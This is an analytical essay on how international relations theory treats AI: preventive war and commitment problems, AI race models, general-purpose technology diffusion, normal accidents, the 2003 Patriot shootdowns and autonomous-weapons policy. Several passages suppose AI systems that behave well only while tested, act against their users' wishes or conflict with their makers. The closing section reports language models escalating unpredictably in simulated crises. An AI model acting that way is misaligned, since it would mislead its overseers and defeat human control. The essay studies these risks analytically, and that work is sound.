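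Their remedy is for the United States to commit credibly not to threaten other countries' survival. They admit this is difficult if everyone is certain the United States will have overwhelming power. A penalty that looks large today may be trivial compared with what the United States could later gain by breaking its promise, and the people in charge, or their aims, may have changed by then.

Political scientists also dispute how much the commitment problem explains. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, reports that Debs and Monteiro showed the classic version cannot explain preventive war by itself. The balance of power often shifts because a state chooses to shift it, so war also requires uncertainty about what that state is doing. In 2003, for example, the United States invaded Iraq over a nuclear programme that did not exist. The two-period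 example supports this, since a rising state that provokes an attack by growing to 0.8 can expect 0.57 minus its own war costs, while one that stops at 0.6 keeps the peace and gets 0.67. A state would therefore have good reason to hold back its AI programme, but only if its rival could see that it was doing so.

Other scholars have proposed a different cause of war: prizes that two sides cannot share. Powerful AI can look like such a prize if only the first country to build it benefits. Powell (2006) argued that these cases are really commitment problems too. On his account, the difficulty would be less in dividing the gains from AI than in trusting the other side to honour the division. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* also gives the commitment problem more weight than private information. It describes a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before one state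 develops superintelligence.

Fearon himself has become one of the stronger critics of that conclusion. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI is unlikely to let any country escape the threat of nuclear retaliation. He compares great-power war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match that the stronger side tended to win, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids the risk it is willing to run. North Korea can deter an invasion despite its tiny economy. If he is right, AI would do little to raise one nuclear state's chance of conquering another, and the case for preventive war would be much weaker.

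In the same chapter, Fearon assesses five AGI security problems listed by the RAND researchers Jim Mitre and Joel Predd. He judges the first two, sudden "wonder weapons" and a shift in the global balance of power, too unlikely to justify intensive arms racing or preemptive attacks. He thinks weapons of mass destruction in the hands of non-experts, and to some extent strategic instability, deserve more attention. He says he has no "considered views" on the remaining problem, artificial entities with their own agency, so his analysis leaves it aside and can rank only the dangers of misuse and conflict between states.

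### Is it an arms race?

The security dilemma starts from a different kind of mistrust. Jervis (1978) wrote one of the best-known discussions of the dilemma, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. As Kreps explains his argument, the dilemma arises when governments cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Fearon contrasts the usual account, in which states are unsure what others want or may come to want, with his own model of preventive war, in which states understand each other perfectly and may still fight.

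Kreps argues that AI makes the dilemma worse because its progress is hidden in datasets, private code and commercial computing clusters, whereas satellites can photograph missile silos. Her remedy, a faster and more open race, depends on partial evidence such as published test results, the computing power a project uses and the energy its data centres consume. States could monitor these without seeing everything a company has built.

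This would help against the uncertainty that drives the security dilemma, but it would do less about a commitment problem. In the two-period example, both states know every number and still go to war, so sharing more information would not prevent the war. Governments also have reasons to hide what they know. Fearon describes how Japan went to war with Russia in 1904 knowing far more about both sides' forces than the Russians did. Japan might have won concessions by revealing its strength, but mere claims would not have convinced the Russians, and if Japan had explained its plans, it might have lost its advantage. A state that had found a new way to attack computer networks with AI would be in a similar position. Kreps acknowledges part of this problem, noting that a state that opens up while its rival does not may put itself at a disadvantage.

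Whether the competition in AI is an arms race depends partly on how "arms race" is defined. In a paper on arming, Fearon goes back to Lewis Richardson, who in 1919 modeled an arms race with a pair of equations. Each state built weapons at a rate that depended on its rival's stock of arms and on its own population's resistance to paying for more. Nobody in Richardson's model makes a decision. Later scholars used the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by arming whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither armed. In both models, two states accumulate arms.

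The competition between the United States and China fits this description only in part. The editors of the volume on the AGI race did not impose a definition of "race" on their contributors, and they cite an article in which Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre identify five separate races between the two countries. Paul Scharre's 2021 article, *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, disputes the arms race label. A strict test is whether one country's AI spending would fall if the other stopped spending. Companies do most frontier development, and they would still compete for customers if Beijing halted its programmes.

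There is also evidence that governments treat commercial AI as a form of state power. Patell and Guest note that the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million. They also cite research on Chinese military writers, who repeatedly linked DeepMind's abilities to American power after the company's AlphaGo program beat the best human players of the board game Go. This belief matters more to the security dilemma than DeepMind's real relationship with Washington, because Chinese officials who see a private laboratory as an arm of the US government may respond as though it were one. State-centric scholars therefore have a good reason not to drop their models simply because companies build the technology.

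Brundage's evidence of a race comes mostly from the companies. He observed in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all had policies under which they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. He wrote that in 2023 companies sometimes held back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 they gave outside testers between a few days and a few weeks. He concedes that better safety procedures explain some of the change but doubts that they explain all of it, because companies were still releasing models with faults they knew about or could easily have found.

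Even if this is not an arms race in Richardson's sense, it could produce the corner-cutting that people fear from one. The label matters mainly because someone who hears "arms race" thinks of a rival army, and is likely to ask how to stay ahead or how to negotiate limits. If the race is mainly commercial, a government may be able to slow much of it at home through regulation, though it would still worry about foreign firms. Brundage sees danger in both the commercial race and the one between states, and he connects them when he warns of a "preemptive war" (what Fearon calls a preventive war) to stop a rival from obtaining powerful AI.

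### Racing to the precipice

A model of a race can include the danger of the technology itself. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first AI, and assumes that this AI will be very powerful and transform the world. Safety precautions slow a team down, so each has a reason to skimp on them. The paper finds that at the Nash equilibrium, where no team would gain by changing only its own choice, more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger of disaster, especially when risk-taking matters more than skill.

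A simple example with two teams shows how the incentive works. Let s, from 0 to 1, be both a team's level of safety and the probability that its AI causes no disaster if that team wins. A team's position in the race is its ability minus s, and the leader wins any tie. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and the other team's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

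The leader raises its safety level only to the point beyond which the follower would rather cut its own safety and overtake. That level equals the leader's advantage in ability divided by enmity, e. If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. Halving enmity to 0.25 raises safety to 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster to 20 per cent. Neither team wants a disaster, but in each case neither would gain by acting more safely alone.

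*Racing to the precipice* finds that the danger can grow as teams learn more about one another. A later paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, shows that the effect depends on what they learn. Teams may compete less if they learn they are far apart, but cut corners to win if they learn they are close. In the example with enmity at 0.5, a lead of 0.1 gives an 80 per cent chance of disaster and a lead of 0.5 gives none. Kreps's hope that openness will calm the race therefore depends on what openness reveals. If it showed that the United States and China were almost level, both might take more risks.

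The teams in these models can be companies, laboratories or governments, so the models do not require state-centrism. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), by contrast, models two states racing to deploy a technology that endangers both. It examines how their willingness to cut corners depends on their relative knowledge, their enmity and how much performance they lose by making the technology safer. One model can thus include both the security dilemma and the danger of the technology.

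In all these models, however, the AI system makes no choices. The teams choose how much to invest in safety, and chance then determines whether the AI causes a catastrophe. The AI cannot behave well during tests and differently afterwards, or help one team against another. This is a sensible way to represent the danger from a badly built reactor, but it is less adequate for a system whose behaviour depends on what it can infer about the people watching it.

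### Assumption or convenience

Modelers leave some things out of these models to keep the problem solvable. *IAEA Solution* (2022) observes that many models of arms and technology races, including the one by Armstrong and colleagues, are static and have a finite, known endpoint. Real competition in AI has no agreed endpoint, and a company that loses one round can try to catch up in the next. The two-period bargaining example simplifies in the same way by assuming a single jump in power. A scholar can add more periods, gradual growth or uncertain estimates and still treat states as the only players and AI as their instrument.

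The danger of the technology is also fairly easy to add to the bargaining model. Suppose there is some chance that the riser's AI ruins the second-period prize for both states, and that an attack now would end the AI programme whoever won. In the peaceful case, with p2 at 0.6, the decliner now attacks if it puts that chance above about 15 per cent. The riser would also lose its prize in the disaster, so the two states share an interest in safer AI that they lack when AI only changes p2. State-centrism allows this addition, and so does the tool framing, as long as the analyst treats the AI system as a faulty machine. Most discussions of AI and preventive war therefore leave out the danger because of a choice about what to study.

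The absence of companies follows more directly from state-centrism. Fearon states that he treats states as rational and unitary, like "billiard balls", throughout his 1995 article, though he grants that irrationality and domestic politics also matter. A firm that refused to work for its own government, or that sold the same system to both sides, could not appear in the model as he wrote it. A modeller could add the firm as a third player with its own payoffs, but the result would no longer be a theory in which only states count.

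The tool framing explains the zero in Singer's formula and much of why AI is never a player in the bargaining and race models. Convenience also plays a part in the models, because a player needs payoffs and nobody knows what payoffs to assign to an AI system. Even a modeller who thinks such systems have aims may therefore use a probability instead. That choice can leave out important behaviour. If an AI system behaved well only while its developers were testing it, a team would overestimate its own safety level, and the more it relied on those tests, the more confident it would be in that mistaken estimate.

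## What does treating AI as a general-purpose technology say about state power?

The bargaining model of preventive war assumes that AI will raise one state's chance of victory but does not explain how. Scholars who treat AI as a general-purpose technology try to explain this. They generally think a state gains power from AI by spreading it through its economy and armed forces, which may take decades, and that building the best system first matters less. Like the bargaining theorists, they ask which state will benefit, and they treat AI as something states use.

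### The three marks

Economists developed the concept of a general-purpose technology to explain long-run growth. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, report that economists largely agree on three features of such technologies. Two of these are great scope for continual improvement and pervasiveness, which means having many kinds of use as well as many kinds of user. Screws are not pervasive in this sense, because although nearly every industry uses them, it uses them only to fasten things together.

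The third mark is complementary innovation, meaning that most of the benefit comes from changes the technology prompts elsewhere. Factory owners who replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came once each machine had its own motor, which required better machine tools and a new factory layout. The first industrial dynamos (electric generators) date from the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on manufacturing productivity until the 1920s.

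Ding and Dafoe concede that the boundary of general-purpose technology is fuzzy. They exclude aircraft engines, which improved steadily and changed warfare but have a limited variety of uses, while some other scholars count aircraft as general-purpose. They found that political scientists had mostly neglected the subject. When they searched the journal database JSTOR in April 2020, 365 articles mentioned general-purpose technology, of which 262 were in economics and 33 in political science or international relations. Security scholars often compared AI to electricity, but few had studied how electricity affected military power.

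### Adoption capacity

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, published in a security journal, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2018) argued that AI resembles electricity or the internal combustion engine more than a weapon. A missile is built to damage a target, whereas AI can steer a swarm of drones, sort intelligence or help a commander coordinate a battle. The image recognition that labels holiday photographs can also search drone footage, as in the US military's Project Maven.

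Horowitz adapted his earlier theory of "adoption capacity", under which two costs determine how a military innovation affects the balance of power. The financial cost depends on the price of the hardware and on whether commercial demand helps pay for development. The organisational cost depends on how much the innovation changes the armed forces' main task or threatens the status of their leading officers. When both costs are low, rivals can copy the innovation quickly, so the first state to adopt it soon loses its lead. High organisational costs can hurt even a rich military, because officers who did well under the old system have reasons to resist a new one.

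The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but at first used its planes mainly as spotters for battleships. The United States and Japan, which had invested less in battleships, turned carriers into mobile airfields. In the Battle of France in 1940, both sides had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, but Germany gained an advantage by combining them in a new way. These cases show that owning a technology is not enough to gain a military advantage. They are weaker evidence for forecasts, because it is easier to call an organisation too rigid after it has failed. Horowitz acknowledges a similar risk of circular reasoning in arguments about military culture.

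The theory also weakens the state-centric assumption that states, as "like units," respond alike to new technology. Horowitz notes that Waltz at first expected states to copy military technologies quickly, and that later research found the process far more complicated. To predict which states will copy which technologies, an analyst has to look inside the state at promotion rules and rivalries between military services. States are still the actors that gain or lose power.

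Horowitz offered two scenarios for the United States and China. If armed forces can adapt civilian AI, it is likely to spread quickly, which could narrow the gap in military capabilities between the two countries, and between others. If the most important military systems have no civilian counterpart, or need computing power that few can afford, early adopters could gain a longer lead, and competition would centre on countries such as the United States, China and Russia. The United States also risks repeating Britain's experience with the carrier. Baele and Bukhari cite his argument about the spread of civilian AI as a reason to doubt that one state will gain a decisive first-mover advantage.

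### What electricity did to armies and navies

Ding and Dafoe disagree with Horowitz's first scenario. They accept that general-purpose technologies develop mainly in the civilian economy, but deny that this lets weaker militaries catch up. To electrify, for example, a military needs engineers, suppliers and repair crews across many branches as well as dynamos, and it will find these more easily in a country whose industry already uses electricity widely. They call this the industrial dependency hypothesis.

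Ding and Dafoe tested their argument on electricity from the 1870s to the Second World War. Electricity affected military power directly through many applications, including searchlights, gun control, telegraphs and radio, and indirectly by raising industrial output. Electric motors supplied under 5 per cent of the power installed in US manufacturing in 1899 and 55 per cent by 1919, and Ding and Dafoe link cheap electricity to the surge in arms production during the First World War. Military adoption was slow. The US Navy could have used radio in 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it, partly because senior officers saw orders from shore as a threat to their authority at sea.

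Hardly anyone foresaw which military uses of electricity would matter. Writers in the 1880s and 1890s imagined electric rays that would destroy armies. The American naval officer Bradley Fiske, who invented more than 130 devices, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". Ten years later, radio and the interception of enemy messages were central to naval war. Someone who judges AI by autonomous weapons alone may likewise miss the uses that turn out to matter.

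To test the role of industrial dependency, Ding and Dafoe compared Britain with Russia. Russia was an early leader in some applications. It had advanced electric mines, and in 1904 it was the first to use radio jamming in combat. But it had no leading electrical companies and depended on foreign suppliers for important parts. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, its army lacked telephones and the skills to encrypt radio messages, so the Germans learned its marching orders. They captured 100,000 men.

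To check whether Russia lagged simply because it was poorer and worse organised, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, which are not a general-purpose technology, and found that Russia came much closer to Britain there. The control is imperfect because Russian submarines relied on German diesel-electric engines, so electricity affected both sides of the comparison. A submarine fleet also needs relatively few specialists, so Russia's better record with submarines is consistent with either a general shortage of engineers or a weak electrical industry. Ding and Dafoe also warn against generalising from one technology.

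They base their forecast for AI on the same history. If AI follows electricity's timetable, counting from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s, though they note evidence that the wait has shortened with successive technologies. They also expect a broad supply of AI engineers to matter more than a few star researchers, and they doubt that AI will let a rising power leapfrog the United States. If they are right about the pace, the fear that drives preventive war is somewhat weaker, because a state that rises gradually has many chances to compensate a worried rival.

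### Diffusion and the rise of great powers

Ding extended the argument from armies to whole economies in his 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. In his theory, when a general-purpose technology appears, some countries train many more people to apply it. It then spreads through most of their industries, and productivity rises faster there than elsewhere. Over time the more productive country gains economic leadership. Ding explained in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding* that the potential users of such a technology include nearly every sector of the economy. He was arguing against the "leading sector" account, in which a country overtakes its rivals by dominating new, fast-growing industries.

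Ding supports the theory with three historical contests. Britain led the First Industrial Revolution because it had many mechanics and engineers who could bring machinery into different trades. In the Second, Germany had famous chemists, but the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts more widely. Japan dominated parts of consumer electronics in the 1980s, while computers spread faster through the US economy. Japan is the most useful case because the leading-sector account implied that it should have overtaken the United States, and it did not. Ding also statistically compares software engineering skills and computer use across a larger group of countries.

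Ding concluded that the United States was then better placed than China to build the skills needed for AI. China scored well on research spending, publications and patents but lagged in software engineering and in firms' use of information technology. He told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that his book does not try to explain everything about Britain's rise, only how technology contributed if it was the driving force.

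In the roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), the reviewers mostly accepted that scholars had paid too much attention to invention. Daniel Drezner doubted that Ding's theory could guide policy, since nobody can be sure beforehand which technologies are general-purpose, and a government would have to act decades before the benefits appeared. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen wanted a way to recognise good training institutions that did not depend on seeing them succeed. Ding replied that these institutions had changed in form, from night lectures for mechanics to computer science degrees, but had kept the same function.

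David Kang pointed out that China, with four times the US population, could match total US output with a quarter of US output per person, which Japan could never have done. Ding answered that national power depends on efficiency as well as size. On a simple measure that multiplies total output by output per person, China would score only a quarter as high as the United States even if their total outputs were equal.

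Ding's figures for Japan are inconsistent, which weakens his reply. He puts Japan's population at about half that of the United States, its peak output per person at about 85 per cent of the US level, and its peak total output at 71 per cent. Half the population at 85 per cent of US output per person would produce only about 43 per cent of the US total, so the two output figures probably use different exchange rates. Japan was a serious rival on either measure, but at 43 per cent it was further from overtaking the United States, which makes Kang's explanation somewhat more plausible.

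### Frontier models or wide use?

By 2026 the best Chinese models were not far behind the best American ones. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, reported estimates that open Chinese models trailed by three to six months, and cited the research group Epoch AI for an estimate nearer seven. An opinion article on the site put the gap at two to three months. These estimates leave out whatever companies keep private. Even the longest estimated gap is short for a country facing US controls on advanced chips, and it fits Horowitz's scenario of rapid spread.

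It is weaker evidence that AI will help countries further down the ranking, since Horowitz had already placed China near the front in 2018. Openly available models provide better evidence about those countries. According to the opinion article, users had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times and built more than 180,000 other models from them.

If models are that close, use should matter more. The Cipher Brief cited Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which ranked the United States 24th in the world for AI adoption at 28 per cent, against 61 per cent in Singapore and 54 per cent in the United Arab Emirates. Ding's theory compares great powers, so testing his forecast would require China's rate on the same measure. A survey of who uses AI also gives little evidence of whether firms have reorganised their work around it, which was the slow part of electrification.

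The opinion article accepts that diffusion decides the contest and argues that China is probably winning it. Its evidence includes more than 100 million daily users of the Doubao chatbot and China's 54 per cent share of the world's new industrial robots. That many users is about 7 per cent of China's population. Downloads of Chinese models come from users everywhere, so they measure China's influence abroad better than adoption at home. Robots are closer to what Ding means by diffusion, but a factory robot may use little AI. Until productivity figures show a clear difference between the two economies, either forecast could be right.

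The military evidence supports the emphasis on organisation. According to the opinion article, approving a vendor and its model for US military use can take more than a year. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that the Pentagon's main obstacle was turning prototypes into systems that people trust in operations. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted an AI strategy on the principle that moving too slowly had become riskier than moving imperfectly. Yet its contract with OpenAI gave access only through the cloud, and an enemy could cut that connection in a war.

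The Cipher Brief concludes from such delays that a lead of a few months means almost nothing militarily. That is too strong, because some uses need little reorganisation. A unit that already breaks into computer networks could use a better model soon after getting access to it, long before an army had changed how it trains its infantry. Horowitz drew a similar distinction when he called Project Maven easy to adopt because sorting video threatened no high-status job. A frontier lead may therefore matter for a few tasks years before diffusion determines who has the advantage in the others. Writers who call AI a "normal technology" base a wider argument on how slow that diffusion is.

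### Cheap prediction and scarce judgment

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay give another reason why a better model may not bring a matching gain in power. *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) treats machine learning as a fall in the cost of prediction, meaning the use of available data to fill in missing information. When the price of one thing falls, demand rises for whatever is used with it, as cheaper cars raise the demand for petrol. Cheaper prediction therefore raises the demand for data and judgment. According to Georgia Tech, Lindsay's university, their account divides a decision into four parts: data about a situation, a prediction from those data, a judgment about how to act in line with goals and values, and the action itself.

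Suppose an air defence system estimates the probability that an aircraft on radar is hostile. Before the crew decides whether to fire, someone must compare the harm of shooting down an airliner with the harm of letting an attacker through. If shooting down an airliner is nine times as bad, the crew should fire only when the probability exceeds 90 per cent, but if the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent. At 80 per cent, a commander who considers the harms equal would fire and one who considers the first nine times as bad would not, though both have the same prediction and neither has miscalculated.

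The example also shows a limit to the argument, since the two commanders would agree if the system were always certain. Better prediction makes human judgment more valuable when it gives people more decisions to make or leaves them with real doubt. Both usually happen in war, because good data are scarce and the enemy tries to deceive. But in some narrow tasks, better prediction could reduce the need for judgment.

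Goldfarb and Lindsay expect armed forces that adopt AI to become more complex, because they must manage data and judgment across many kinds of decision. They also expect enemies to attack that data and judgment, for example by feeding a system false information, making wars more prone to friction and dispute than the picture of fast robotic battles suggests. Their earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), described human judgment as both an organisational strength and a strategic liability. For the United States and China, the argument implies that having better models would do little for the side with worse data or more confused command. It does not establish which side that is.

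Practitioners' statements in 2026 mostly fit the theory. Estes's list of what battlefield AI needs begins with clean data and includes clear authority and human accountability. Ukraine's use of AI in autonomous drones is a partial exception, because the machine does part of what a pilot once did. Neither example measures how judgment affects success in war, and the theory still hasn't been tested that way.

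### Electricity does not choose

The comparison with electricity corrects the image of AI as a single weapon that one country will finish first. It draws attention to training, factories and military bureaucracy, and gives reasons to doubt that a lead in research will quickly become a lead in state power. But unlike electricity, some AI systems can make decisions. Ding and Dafoe list this autonomy as a distinctive feature and a reason for caution about their forecast.

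Horowitz limited his argument to narrow AI. He doubted that one country could get far enough ahead in general AI to lock in its advantage, and he left other questions about general AI to others. Later writers have applied the comparison with electricity to systems he set aside. Srivastava and Bullock (2024), in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, call frontier AI more like electricity than a specific weapon. They include companies as holders of power and describe a recent overview of AI in international politics as largely state-centric. They also consider autonomous models that might take more control over governing decisions and come into conflict with the people who made them. Frontier AI could resemble electricity and still develop in this way, but a theory based on electricity doesn't cover conflict between a technology and its makers.

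Electricity harmed some of its users. The Russian army at Tannenberg might have been safer with no radios than with radios it could not encrypt. But the harm came from German eavesdropping, and better training would have solved much of the problem. A theory of diffusion can explain such harm as a result of adopting a technology badly. It is less clear that more skilled users would solve the problem if an AI system weighed a decision differently from the people it served.

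Suppose first that an AI system could supply judgment faithfully, by working out how a particular commander would weigh an airliner against a missile and acting on it. The system would still be a tool, but the theories would change a good deal. Goldfarb and Lindsay's claim that AI makes people more important would lose its main support, and the advantage would pass to whatever remained scarce, such as data or computing power. The wide base of engineers that Ding emphasizes would matter less if a system could adapt itself to each factory. The long delay before AI spreads through the economy might then shrink, and having the best model might matter more, because the model would do much of the work of spreading itself. Wei and Solingen raise a similar possibility when they ask whether AI is a special case, since it may replace workers quickly and drive its own spread.

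In Horowitz's theory the effect could go either way, because armies would need fewer retrained specialists but senior officers would have more status to lose. He also thought that autocracies, because they distrust their own people, would find it attractive to let algorithms make some military decisions. If so, China might delegate such decisions sooner than the United States, though a leader who distrusts his generals may also distrust a machine he cannot question.

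A system with faulty or conflicting judgment would cause a deeper problem, because all these theories assume that a state becomes stronger as it uses AI more widely and skilfully. Suppose each decision a system makes as its user would want is worth 1 to the state, and each one it makes against the user's wishes is worth −5. A state whose systems comply 90 per cent of the time gains 0.4 per decision on average, and the break-even point is about 83 per cent. At 80 per cent, the state loses 0.2 per decision, so wider adoption weakens it, and a country with 60 per cent adoption would be worse off than one with 28 per cent.

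The numbers are invented, but they show a variable that the theories leave out, which is whether a government's AI systems do what it wants. A scholar could add it and still study states. The long delay that Ding and Dafoe describe would help, because armed forces would have time to find out where the systems fail to do this before depending on them. If AI shortens the delay by doing the work of adoption itself, they will have less time.

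## How does the tool framing handle accidents and autonomous weapons?

Armed forces have long used machines that sometimes do things nobody ordered. Security scholars have a well-developed theory of why this happens, covering reactors, warning radars and air-defence missiles. The theory fits easily with the tool framing, because a machine that malfunctions is still a tool, but it is harder to apply to a system that works properly towards an aim its users do not share.

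### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow set out the theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984), drawing on the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent, but operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. They concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply.

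Perrow argued that accidents of this sort are unavoidable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, each step quickly triggers the next, with little slack and no time to stop and think. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, and a university is complex but loosely coupled, so one cancelled lecture rarely disrupts a department. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because such a system will have one sooner or later, not because they are frequent. He also warned that safety devices can increase the danger, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

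In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested this against the record of US nuclear forces. He found a good deal of evidence against the rival "high reliability" school, which held that discipline, training and backup systems could make dangerous organisations very safe. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a sentry at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder on the fence, apparently a bear, and set off sabotage alarms at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin the wrong alarm rang, and pilots headed for the runway in interceptors armed with nuclear weapons before an officer stopped them.

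In 1968 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. The air force had sent it there to watch the radar, so that commanders could tell a technical failure from a Soviet attack. If one of its bombs had gone off, this safeguard would have produced what looked like evidence of an attack. Sagan added that military organisations often have reasons to hide close calls, so they learn less from them than they should. Still, nobody has started a nuclear war by accident. Optimists can cite that record as support, but good luck could also explain it.

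Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, brought this tradition to AI in *Technology Roulette* (2018). He argued that technological superiority is not the same as security, because an accident in one country's laboratory or armed forces can harm everyone else. He used "loss of control" broadly, to cover accidents, unexpected interactions and sabotage. He doubted that a person in the decision chain gives much protection, since that person often depends on information from other machines and may have only seconds to act. He wanted the United States to plan with its rivals for accidents. Danzig drops the idea that users get the effects they want, but he still treats states as the main source of the danger and the main remedy.

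### The Patriot in 2003

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system can track an object, classify it and, in automatic mode, fire at it unless the crew intervenes. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people. On 23 March a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning from a mission. The computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to respond and believed they were firing in self-defence. British investigators found that the classification criteria were too broad, that the battery lacked some of its communications and identification equipment, and that the Tornado's own identification signal had probably failed.

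On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after the system showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer had ordered the launchers made ready but had not meant to order a launch. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

Neither shootdown needed a dramatic failure, because an error rate that looks excellent in testing can be deadly when many friendly aircraft are flying. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, pointed out that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriots faced nine ballistic missile attacks. If a computer mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong.

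The Army later changed its procedures and training. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, thought crews had learned to trust the system too readily. He also doubted that adding supervisors would help much, since people are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right. His warning was about the people using the Patriot. The engineers who tightened its classification criteria did not have to worry that the system would find a way around them.

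### Control over the use of force

A person approved the shot at the Tornado, so requiring human approval would not have saved its crew. Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 partly because of such cases. Under most versions of the idea, the operator must understand the weapon, know enough about the target and its surroundings, and have the time and means to call off an attack. Sharing4Good's *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* reports that the campaign Stop Killer Robots wants a treaty that guarantees such control.

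The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two tests in 2018. A system must respond to the relevant human reasons, which they call tracking, and someone who understands the system must be answerable for what it does, which they call tracing. The tracking test goes beyond the usual debate, because a weapon with unwanted aims would fail it even if an officer approved every strike.

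Governments have accepted weaker requirements. A December 2025 draft from the Group of Governmental Experts that negotiates on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Turkey later said, according to a United Nations transcript, that such wording does not require constant direct human control. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, relaying a Washington Post story, reports that the two countries removed requirements that a person verify targets chosen by AI and that weapons operate "predictably" and "reliably".

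Anews reports in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) that on 21 November 2026 the convention's members agreed to spend two years drafting an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations. Some governments want new rules because, as ThePrint reports, the laws of war place duties on states and individuals but not on machines. This gap reflects the tool framing, since the law assumes there is always somebody to hold responsible.

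US policy on autonomous weapons rests mainly on Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human input. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a looser standard than campaigners want. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* stressed that the policy neither bans such weapons nor requires a "human in the loop". Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials, though some categories are exempt. The 2023 version added ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group but, according to Breaking Defense, no major new limits.

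That version may not last long. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered a new one within 90 days and a review every year, and in July Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. Senator Ruben Gallego feared that a hurried rewrite would shorten testing, and in questions his office published, he asked the defense secretary how the new text would prevent friendly fire by autonomous systems. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the definition should also cover the software that assigns targets to whole fleets of drones. In Perrow's terms, that software tightly couples many weapons, so one bad classification could launch more than one missile.

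An October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, suggests that much depends on how AI systems are managed in practice. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report show* (2026), the office surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment. Ten projects are too few to generalise from, and some were at an early stage, but a fault that engineers could easily repair stays in place if nobody is watching for it.

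Washington and Beijing have agreed on only one point, which is narrower. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not a treaty and has no means of verification. It also leaves out warning systems and software that advises leaders, where Sagan found much of the trouble, so a president who launched because of a false alarm would still be keeping to it.

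### Language models in simulated crises

Leaders might also take advice from language models. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had eight copies of a model run eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from diplomatic messages to a nuclear strike, and another model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models ten times in each of three scenarios and scored every action by how much it escalated the conflict. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to about 26 even in the scenario that began without an invasion or a cyberattack. Nuclear strikes were rare and came most often from a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training.

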